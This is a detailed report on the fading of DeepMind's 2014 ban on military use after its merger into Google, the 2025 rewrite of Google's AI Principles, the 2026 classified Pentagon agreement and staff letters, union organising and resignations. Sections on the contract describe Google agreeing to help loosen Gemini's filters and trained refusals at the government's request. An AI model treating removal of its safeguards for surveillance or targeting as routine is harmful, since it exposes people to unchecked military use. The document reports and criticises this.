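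These profits could not have paid for independence, because they would have disappeared as soon as Google stopped buying from DeepMind. Even in its profitable years, DeepMind relied on a written assurance that Google would support it for at least twelve months. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries, but the term sheet had offered ten years of support.

### Why Google refused

The best-supported explanation is that Google considered AI too valuable to its business to let its leading laboratory go. Pichai gave this reason in 2016, and people familiar with the talks have attributed the same view to Porat and other executives. It would also explain the effect of Giannandrea's departure and Alphabet's willingness to separate a drug company.

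Although DeepMind had earned Google little by the time of the talks, Pichai was mainly concerned with what AI would be worth later. Google also benefited from keeping DeepMind's researchers away from Facebook and Apple, whatever they produced. Some insiders doubted even DeepMind's best-known contribution. They told Hodson in 2019 that its claims about cutting energy bills at Google's data centres were overblown, since Google had used algorithms for that purpose long before it bought DeepMind.

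It is harder to explain why Google signed the 2018 term sheet if it thought DeepMind too valuable to release. Part of the reason is probably the licence, which would have let Google keep using the technology. It also seems more likely that Pichai thought the terms acceptable at first and then changed his mind than that Google was playing for time. He is unlikely to have let the plan go to Alphabet's board if he had never meant to carry it out. There is some evidence for stalling, since the talks kept the founders hoping for more than five years, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back by two years the date when they could leave with all their money from the sale.

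The money Google had already spent on DeepMind is a weaker explanation for its refusal, although Google reportedly gave that reason. Refusing a new structure couldn't recover the money, and in 2018 Google had been ready to commit several times what DeepMind had cost it so far. The argument makes more sense as a claim about future returns. A nonprofit pays no dividends, so Google could have profited from its investment only through whatever rights to the technology it kept.

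Distrust of independent directors, like those in the 3-3-3 plan, probably contributed to the plan's failure. Musk and Hoffman had served on the ethics board and then backed OpenAI, and Google's advisory council collapsed in 2019. In 2021 Google gave the review of DeepMind's work to a body made up mostly of Google executives. This evidence is circumstantial, and Google could have addressed the concern by insisting on different directors or an Alphabet majority.

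It was also easier for Google to refuse once its founders had left their jobs, since Page had been more sympathetic than Pichai. But Page and Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes throughout the talks, even after they left, and could have insisted on a separation if they had wanted one badly enough. Either they had lost interest or Pichai had persuaded them.

Personal quarrels are the weakest explanation for the plan's failure. Google raised its objections in November 2016 and abandoned the term sheet in 2018, more than a year before Suleyman went on leave. Bad relations between the founders may have weakened DeepMind in the negotiations, and may be one reason some people liked the idea of dividing it, but they don't explain why Google wanted to keep the research.

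### Why DeepMind could not leave without permission

Google refused, and DeepMind could not leave anyway because of the contracts over staff and intellectual property.

DeepMind's legal position was, if anything, worse after the talks. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2022 (2023) lists three people who served as directors that year, none of them a founder, and records that other Alphabet companies directly employed the whole workforce. The report for 2024 has the same statement about the workforce. Anyone who took over DeepMind Technologies Limited would therefore have acquired a company with no employees of its own. The reports don't give the date of this arrangement, so it may not have existed during the talks.

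Hassabis did have the loyalty of his researchers. Hodson thought this gave him considerable power over Google, since many of them felt closer to him than to the company. If he had resigned and a few hundred of them had followed, Google would have kept the code but lost many of the people who understood it. That threat may well have brought Google back to the talks in 2017 and 2018.

To use it, Hassabis would have had to give up Google's computers and risk a long lawsuit. Suleyman left DeepMind and later Google, but Hassabis stayed. When Axios asked him in January 2026 whether he felt pressure to make money from advertising, he replied that there was no "immediate pressure to make ... knee-jerk decisions".

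## How did the ban lose its force after DeepMind was merged into Google?

DeepMind remained a separate laboratory inside Google for two years after the talks ended. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, and the combined unit's research now goes into Gemini, which Google sells to armies as well as companies. Google uses policies and contracts to control what those customers may do with Gemini, and the 2014 ban doesn't appear in any of the public ones. The dates and job titles below come mostly from Google's announcements, and the terms of its latest Pentagon deal come from people who described them to journalists.

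### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which competed for staff and computing power. Google Brain researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the design that made ChatGPT possible, and DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold. But OpenAI had released a popular chatbot before either laboratory did. In April 2023 Pichai merged the two as Google DeepMind.

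Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Fortune (2026) calls the merger a "massive structural shift", and much of it favoured him. He gained Brain's researchers and took charge of Gemini, the family of models Google hoped would help it catch up. In DeepMind's early years he had wanted to gather the best developers into a single team, and the merger was the closest he had come to doing so.

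In return he gave up DeepMind's distance from the rest of Google. Ten people familiar with his career there told Reuters (2025) that after the sale he and his co-founders had tried to isolate the laboratory from corporate interference. Such isolation was no longer realistic once he ran the group that built Google's main AI product. When Reuters asked about his long push for autonomy, a Google spokesperson said DeepMind had looked for the best structure for its goals and "naturally that evolves over time".

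Hassabis may have thought this a good exchange, since someone who cares about how the first AGI turns out might prefer running the team most likely to build it over holding three of nine board seats. But the seats would have come with a charter or a contract, while his authority after 2023 depended on a job that Pichai had given him and could redefine.

The unit then took on more of Google's commercial work. In October 2024 Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, into Google DeepMind, and the teams that serve outside software developers followed early in 2025. That June Pichai also made Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, chief AI architect and asked him to get its models into products faster. Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and would answer to Pichai as chief AI architect while still answering to Hassabis as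 chief technology officer.

### Hassabis becomes chairman

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis set out the terms in two messages to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, became the unit's senior vice president, responsible for Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that nobody inherited the title of chief executive.

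In an ordinary company, the chairman leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Neither message mentions a board for Google DeepMind, or any decision that Kavukcuoglu can't make without Hassabis's consent. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research".

Hassabis presented the change as his own choice, telling staff that he felt AGI was close and that he wanted time to influence what came next. He had been moving away from the chief executive's duties for a year, according to Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. One engineer gave Nolan a less flattering account, saying that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him. Google was also behind its competitors that summer and had missed three release dates for its next large model, so Pichai had a business reason to want closer control regardless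 of what Hassabis wanted.

*Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers worry a longstanding firewall between the laboratory and Google is breaking down. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to California, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting, and told her that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu and that Hassabis and much of its leadership would stay in London.

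If Nolan's paraphrase is accurate, the spokesperson's assurance covers only research autonomy, whereas in 2021 DeepMind had claimed "operational autonomy". Research autonomy lets scientists choose what to study and how, but it need not give them any say over who buys the results. Google's statement may therefore be true, but it has little bearing on a ban on military use.

### How the research reaches an army

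If a researcher in London found a way to make a model better at spotting small objects in photographs, a defence ministry could be using it some months later.

1. The researcher's colleagues add the method to the training of the next Gemini model, along with a great many other improvements.
2. Google Cloud puts the finished model on sale. Customers reach it through an API, or application programming interface, which lets their own software send the model text or pictures and receive its answers.
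3. The defence ministry buys access, and an analyst sends the model satellite photographs and asks for a list of vehicles.
4. Google's policies, the model's safety training, any filters around it and the ministry's contract together determine whether the analyst gets an answer.

Nobody in this sequence has to start a military project. The researcher was working on photographs in general, and the engineers who trained the model wanted it to be good at everything. When the founders negotiated the ban in 2013, DeepMind had almost no products, and an order for its staff to work for an army would have been fairly easy to notice. With a general-purpose model, the decision to serve an army comes when the model is sold, and people outside the laboratory may make it.

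Google can monitor its ordinary cloud service for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules, but a classified network is closed to nearly everyone without a security clearance. Employees who improve Gemini would probably never learn how the military used it there, a worry one Google DeepMind researcher described in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

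The US military uses Gemini widely on its unclassified systems. The Next Web reported that Google had made it available there to three million Pentagon personnel. The War Department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, though the platform also carries other companies' models. Many personnel presumably use Gemini to write emails and summarise documents, but even that would be a military purpose under every reported wording of the ban.

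### Does selling Gemini break the ban?

How the ban lost its force depends on whether it applied to DeepMind's technology no matter who used it, to DeepMind's staff, or only to uses that DeepMind approved. The difference matters if, for example, a defence ministry rents Gemini to sort intelligence reports and suggest which sites to bomb.

If the ban follows the technology and Gemini counts as DeepMind's, Google has broken the ban. Hassabis's phrase was "technology coming out of DeepMind", and Gemini comes out of a unit that has DeepMind's name and that he ran when it was created. Gemini also contains some of DeepMind's technology, although nobody could now separate the two laboratories' contributions. Google could reply that Gemini is a joint product and that much of it descends from Google Brain's work, including the transformer. That reply is not very convincing, because a promise that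 Google could escape by mixing in other research would have meant little in 2014.

No one has published the contract's definition of DeepMind's technology. Google's lawyers would have a better argument if the contract defined it as whatever the company's employees produced. DeepMind Technologies Limited still exists, but according to its accounts, other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. Under that definition, the ban could still be in force but cover nothing made since the staff moved.

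If the ban binds only DeepMind as an organisation, it is mostly irrelevant to the ministry, because Google DeepMind's staff built a general model and Google Cloud sold it. The ban could still matter if the ministry wants something that Gemini has been trained to refuse. Engineers can loosen an external filter without changing the model, but removing a trained refusal may require retraining it. The people best able to do that work at Google DeepMind, and if they did it for a defence ministry, they would be doing military work and breaking the ban even on this reading. Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly includes a duty to help with such adjustments, though nobody has reported who carries them out.

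The organisation that the promise covered may also no longer exist. The promise was made about a London laboratory of fewer than a hundred people, and it doesn't obviously extend to a unit of about 6,000, many of whom came from Google Brain and had never been under the ban. If it protected only the old laboratory, it would have protected nobody after the merger.

On the approval reading, Google could sell Gemini to the ministry without a breach as long as it never asked DeepMind. But Google DeepMind takes part in some decisions about defence customers. Its vice president of global affairs, Tom Lue, told staff in January 2026 that it had a "robust process" for evaluating defence partnerships, according to Claw Times, citing a Business Insider report based on a recording of the meeting. If that process approved the sale, DeepMind would have given the approval that the ban forbids. Google could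 then have kept the promise by skipping the review, which is strange enough to raise doubt that anyone intended the ban to work this way.

The 2014 bargain is still best read as banning military use of DeepMind's technology when DeepMind or Google supplies it to others. On that reading, Google's sales of Gemini to the military break the ban, unless someone had validly ended or changed it first.

### The AI Principles of 2018

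Google's own policy had meanwhile taken over the ban's role. After staff revolted in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google decided not to renew it. That June Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

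Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas other than weapons, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and veterans' healthcare. A ban on military use would cover all of these. Anyone at DeepMind who followed Google's AI Principles instead of the ban after 2018 had already given up most of what the ban covered, except its prohibition on weapons.

It isn't clear when that substitution happened. The Principles applied to the whole company, so on paper they probably covered DeepMind from the first day, and for some years it may have had both sets of rules. In 2021 Google gave the final review of DeepMind's work to its own executives. The 2023 merger removed any remaining doubt, because Google could hardly have applied different policies to people from Brain and DeepMind who were building the same model. By January 2026 Lue was judging defence partnerships by Google's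 Principles. No published account includes an announcement that the Principles had replaced the ban.

DeepMind and Hassabis made another promise in 2018. Along with Jeff Dean, they pledged to take no part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill people without a human decision, and to give no support to anyone who did. Turner, the researcher who left over the Pentagon deal, quotes the pledge in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay posted under the name TurnTrout. The pledge was a public statement organised by campaigners, with no contract behind it, and was much narrower than the ban. The signatories probably wanted to influence other companies and governments. It is less likely that DeepMind signed because some people there doubted that the sale agreement already kept its technology out of every kind of weapon.

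### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the Principles with a version that had no list of excluded uses. Hassabis announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society. They gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a specialised research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and other bodies had since published their own guidance on it. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

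The second reason explains why Google would drop its exclusion of weapons. Democracies need weapons for their armies, and someone who wants them to stay ahead of China may reasonably think it wrong to withhold the best technology from them. But it's a poor explanation for dropping the exclusion of surveillance, which applied only to surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and so would not have restricted a democracy that respected them. Google may have wanted to avoid arguing with each customer about what the norms were, but Hassabis and Manyika did not say so.

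Under the new version, Google commits to proceeding where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Lue described the same test to staff in January 2026, saying the main question about a defence partnership was whether its benefits "substantially exceed the risks".

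A test of this kind works very differently from a list. If someone proposed software that chooses targets for missiles, a reviewer under the 2018 rules would ask whether its main purpose was to injure people, and the answer would decide the matter. Under the 2025 rules, the reviewer can count a shorter war and fewer misdirected missiles as benefits and weigh them against the risk of error. That may well lead to a better decision in some cases, but the reviewer works for the company that wants the sale, and an outsider who disagrees with the result can't show that Google broke a rule.

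| | 2014 ban | 2018 AI Principles | 2025 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | DeepMind's founders and Google, as a term of the sale | Google | Google |
| What it barred | Military use, plus intelligence, surveillance or weapons, depending on the account | Weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology that causes overall harm or contravenes human rights | No listed use; benefits must substantially outweigh risks |
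| Who could change it | Unknown; possibly the two parties, one of which owned the other | Google alone | Google alone |

Turner quotes Hassabis as claiming after the rewrite that "nothing's changed about our principles", and contrasts this with the post that Hassabis co-signed. Hassabis may have meant that Google still respects human rights and international law, which the new text mentions. But his remark is wrong as a description of the two documents, because the exclusions were the most specific part of the first and are missing from the second.

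### The agreement with the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google and other large AI companies. It then pressed them to make their models available on classified networks without the usual restrictions on customers. These networks are used for sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

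In February 2026 Turner told colleagues that, according to press reports, Google had already accepted the Pentagon's use of its model for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work and had removed some of the model's restrictions. *Why I left Google DeepMind* reproduces the message. On 16 April The Information reported that Google and the Pentagon were negotiating a classified deal. According to Reuters (2026), which summarised the report, Google had proposed wording to prevent domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

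The two sides signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, a person told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). More than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter against the deal the same day. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its existing contract and that the new terms included API access to its models.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports list only seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first press release (Breaking Defense, 2026). The companies would put their AI on networks at Impact Level 6, which holds information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which is understood to hold more sensitive material.

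The War Department wrote that the agreements were for "lawful operational use" and would help personnel make decisions in combat. It listed three areas of work: warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations (running the department). Hassabis had said that Google promised in 2014 not to use DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", which covers the first two areas.

Some Google staff object to the company's work for the Pentagon and also to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract of about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

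### Whether the terms bind

Neither party has published the contract. The reported wording comes from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. People who knew the terms also described them to the Financial Times, so the main points don't depend on one outlet's sources.

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, a term that covers target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. They also agree that it isn't meant for such uses.
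- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second point uses "should not", which usually expresses a recommendation. Lawyers normally write "shall not" when they draft a prohibition. Legal experts told Nolan that the sentence places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, said that under these terms the government could do anything lawful, and Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that got in the way.

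Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for millions of American phones from a data broker and asks Gemini to work out who attended certain protests. If Gemini refuses, the Pentagon can ask Google to change the settings, and Google must help. If Google objects that this is domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon can answer that the purchase is legal, as Nolan's experts say it currently is, and that Google has no veto over lawful decisions. Google could perhaps still complain, delay or decline to renew the contract, but under the published wording it's hard to see what a court would order the Pentagon to stop doing.

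The restriction would be weak even if the Pentagon treated it as binding. The word "domestic" leaves out everybody outside the United States, including DeepMind's staff in London. The restriction allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, but the contract as reported doesn't define "appropriate". The clause may add nothing to the Pentagon's own directive, which already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and which the department can rewrite. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

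It's even unclear whether human oversight would make domestic mass surveillance acceptable, because the phrase about oversight comes at the end of the sentence and could apply to both surveillance and weapons. Kent Walker, now Alphabet's president of global affairs, probably meant it to apply only to weapons, since his memo to staff listed surveillance first and then "use in connection with autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight". Google could have removed the ambiguity with a comma or a second sentence if it had cared a great deal about the point.

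OpenAI appears to have obtained better terms than Google. Google agreed to adjust its safety mechanisms on request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought OpenAI's contract included some real guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, but warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

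These experts were judging a few leaked sentences, and the rest of the document could change their assessment. It might define "appropriate" or give Google a right to terminate. In July Warren wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the eight contracts except that they allowed any lawful operational use on classified systems, and she asked for their full text. But if Google's contract had a strong protection elsewhere, the company had a strong reason to mention it in April, when its own researchers were publicly accusing it of having none.

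### Google's case for defence work

The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* describes a memo of 28 April in which Walker gave staff the company's reasons. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and believed it was important to support national security in a thoughtful and responsible way. He said that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from the technology, and that Google had done classified work before, including on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He added that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems for any purpose, including national security, and that Google's approach was in line with that of other major AI laboratories.

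A spokesperson added that Google was offering access to its commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms" and considered this a responsible way to support national security. Google also said it remained committed to a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Hassabis agrees with the policy. At the January meeting he told staff that Google was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts and that he was "very comfortable" with this. He thinks a company with Google's abilities has a duty to work with democratically elected governments where it can help make the world safer.

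The argument about democracies is the strongest part of the case. An elected government answers to voters and courts in a way that Google's executives don't, and many people would rather have it decide how to defend the country than a company that sells advertising. A supplier that could veto military operations would hold a good deal of political power that nobody had voted to give it. But the argument relies on the law to restrain the government, and the law doesn't yet deal adequately with AI. If it's legal to buy and analyse everyone's location records, then permitting any "lawful" use lets the Pentagon do so.

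Walker's point about open-source software is less persuasive. If free models were good enough, the Pentagon would have had little reason to pay for Gemini. He could have made a better argument from the other contracts. OpenAI and Musk's company xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks, and several more companies were about to, so a refusal by Google alone would not have kept AI off those networks. His examples of earlier classified work don't help much either, because translating for diplomats is very different from choosing targets.

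The deal is unlikely to put Gemini inside a missile soon. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that current language models were too slow and too large for something like a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems. Google also still turns down some military work. On the day Google confirmed the classified deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had quietly dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm project, according to The Next Web. But Google made that decision itself and could decide differently about the next project.

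### Has Google ever said that the ban ended?

No one at Google is known to have said publicly whether or when the 2014 ban ended. Walker defended the Pentagon deal by citing Google's long history of defence work, but the ban was supposed to keep DeepMind's technology out of such work. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the ban in the messages about the August reorganisation.

Hassabis came closest to acknowledging a formal change to the 2014 contract when he told Perrigo in 2025 that "we've updated things recently", though he may have meant only the AI Principles. His later claim that nothing had changed about "our principles" is hard to reconcile with such a change, unless he no longer counted the ban among them. The critical commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes the Pentagon deal as the kind of deal Hassabis ruled out as a condition of selling DeepMind.

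The ban could have lost its force in several ways. It might have had an expiry date. The parties could have cancelled it, perhaps at the time of the merger, when Hassabis had something to gain in exchange. Google's lawyers may believe that it still exists but doesn't cover Gemini. Or it may have fallen out of use as DeepMind's research became part of Google's products and the people who might have objected either left or changed their minds. The last explanation fits the public record best, because it requires no secret amendment and explains why nobody can say when the ban ended. If it is right, Google may still be formally bound by the promise, and whoever is entitled to enforce it has chosen not to.

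## What have DeepMind's staff done to restore the ban?

Since 2024, DeepMind's employees have tried to restore something like the 2014 ban through letters, private lobbying, resignations and a union. None of these efforts is known to have ended a military contract, though one resignation led Google to relax its rules on what former staff may say in public. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who saw documents or interviewed staff, who were often anonymous. The main source for the lobbying in early 2026 is one participant's account.

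### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, TIME reported that August. They wrote that they were worried by reports of Google's contracts with military organisations. They linked to an April TIME report that Google was supplying the Israeli military with cloud computing and AI under Project Nimbus, and to stories alleging that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza. They named no army in the letter itself, and said it was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict".

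The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders for three things:

- an investigation into whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- an end to military users' access to DeepMind's technology;
- a new governance body to stop military clients from using the technology in future.

The second request amounts to the 2014 ban, if the ban is taken to cover DeepMind's technology wherever it is used. But the passages TIME quotes from the letter appeal to DeepMind's mission statement and Google's AI Principles, and the 2014 promise appears only in TIME's own account of the background. Staff had good reason to rely on the Principles, because they were public and the contract of sale was secret. However, the Principles allowed many sales to armies, so the signatories were asking for more than the Principles required.

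A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company complied with its Principles, that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud, and that the work was not aimed at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The signatories had already objected in the letter that this statement didn't deny that the technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. One of them told TIME the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

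Ibrahim replied to the letter at the June staff meeting. Her assurance about what DeepMind itself would build did not address the letter's concern, which was Google Cloud's customers. Google can enforce its terms of service on those customers only if it sees what they do, and several employees had told TIME in April that Google had little insight into how governments used its systems, for privacy reasons. Three months after the letter, Google had done none of the three things the letter had asked for, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

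Google may not have been free to meet the second request. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. If so, Google would have had to breach the contract to cut off the Israeli military and keep its earlier promise to DeepMind's founders.

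### The union at the London office

Staff in London next sought a more permanent say by organising through United Tech and Allied Workers, the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the union drive to Google's decision in 2025 to drop its commitments on weapons and surveillance.

The CWU and another large union, Unite, had already brought a case involving Google UK to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee published its decision on 21 November 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025)). In May 2026, a DeepMind spokesperson said that neither Google UK nor Google DeepMind had a recognised union.

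In early May 2026, a week after Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, the two unions wrote to management asking for voluntary recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 98 per cent had backed the request in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind. The union released the percentage but not the number of votes, and DeepMind pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much support the union has in an office of more than 1,000 people.

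The organisers want Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also want it to restore its 2018 exclusions on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

The oversight body would revive the idea behind the 2014 ethics board. A right of refusal is new, but it would probably achieve less than it appears to, because an engineer could use it to turn down a project on recognising tanks but not to stop an army from using general improvements to Gemini.

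Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The parties had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, before the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)). A spokesperson said Google had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

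That wording turned out to matter, because by 1 December, with the staff about to vote on the union, management was arguing that they could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies they worked on. This account comes from *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which is sympathetic to the union and based on interviews with two anonymous organisers and Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October. Management has a good legal argument, because when the committee imposes recognition on a British employer, the union gains a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and anything else needs the employer's agreement.

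The union would negotiate for all 1,200 staff in London if a simple majority of those voting supported it. If 700 people voted, 351 votes would be enough. Organisers hope more than half the staff will vote, which would make the result harder for Google to dismiss. Even if the union wins, Google could decline to discuss the Pentagon.

The union would then have to rely on the threat of disruption. Its wider campaign includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes over matters such as working conditions and the allocation of duties, so a strike over the right to refuse work would be more likely to be protected than one over Google's choice of customers. Liguori told Steinhorn that nobody was close to a strike.

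In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so this was probably not a concession to DeepMind's organisers.

### Turner's attempt to stop the Pentagon deal

While the union recruited in London, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to persuade a few powerful people. The following account relies mainly on his essay of 15 July 2026, posted under the name TurnTrout. Turner paraphrased private conversations as little as possible and warned readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly."

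Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. In January 2026 officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot dead at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, to ask that Google stop, but none of them replied.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic, a rival AI company, a deadline to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner then tried to keep Google from accepting the terms Anthropic was refusing. At a conference in Paris he asked Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, for a public statement. Russell's association promised to poll its members on whether to support Anthropic, but according to Turner it never did.

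Turner thought petitions, sit-ins and even the departure of 100 research engineers would fail inside Google, but that Pichai might listen if about ten hard-to-replace people, or perhaps just one, threatened to leave. Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-lead of Gemini, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

To show Dean that he had support, Turner posted about the Pentagon's demands in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he contacted them privately about a petition. Turner says about 250 people from Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. They asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed their red lines.

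Dean co-signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and he met Turner for lunch. Turner doesn't think Dean used his influence to stop Google's own deal, but that is a guess about conversations Turner didn't hear.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner, none of them had evaluated it by the time Google signed, and senior managers had insisted all along that Google wouldn't sign. He says Hassabis then maintained that Google's AI Principles "haven't changed", although Google rewrote them in February 2025.

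The publicly documented parts of this story are reliable. The New York Times reported on the petition, and Dean's name is on a court document. Turner is the only source for what the managers told him and how the policy staff treated his proposal. The policy staff may have read it and concluded that the Pentagon would never accept it, an objection Turner anticipates in an appendix. The objection is strong, since the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for insisting on similar limits. Still, OpenAI appears to have won better terms than Google, so there seems to have been some room to bargain.

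### The letter to Pichai and three resignations

The largest protest came on 27 April 2026, the day Google signed the agreement. Staff from across the company sent Pichai an open letter opposing it, which soon had more than 600 signatures. The letter came too late to affect the negotiations, but Turner's petition had arrived two months earlier and had not stopped the deal either. On 28 April, Walker told staff that Google was proud of its work with defence departments.

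Turner left in June. He wrote that Google had provided its AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, on terms even weaker than OpenAI's, and that he could not stay "in good conscience".

A Google director resigned over the deal at about the same time, according to *Only choice to resign* (2026), a news story reposted on an anonymous blog. He said he had signed an open letter on military work in 2018, and he quoted the exclusions of weapons and surveillance that Pichai had published that year. He argued that the agreement contradicted these exclusions and made his resignation "unavoidable". The blog is a weak source, but the reasons it gives are plausible for someone who joined the earlier protest and then saw Google withdraw what the protesters had won.

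Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, objected to Google's work for Israel as well as the Pentagon. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. While on maternity leave, she followed the war in Gaza and learned about Project Nimbus. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team, asking how they could do "AI for good" and not even talk about Nimbus. She told Breese that a senior manager refused to put the subject on the agenda of a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against aggressive language.

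Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using up her sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In a letter to colleagues, she said she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

She thinks the greatest danger may come when the technology works exactly as designed, whereas DeepMind's founders were partly motivated by a fear of extinction. In an interview for Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she objected that companies were giving up both their restrictions on how customers used AI and their power to monitor that use. She also said she had come to see her energy research as part of Google's "ethics washing", because it gave the company something admirable to talk about.

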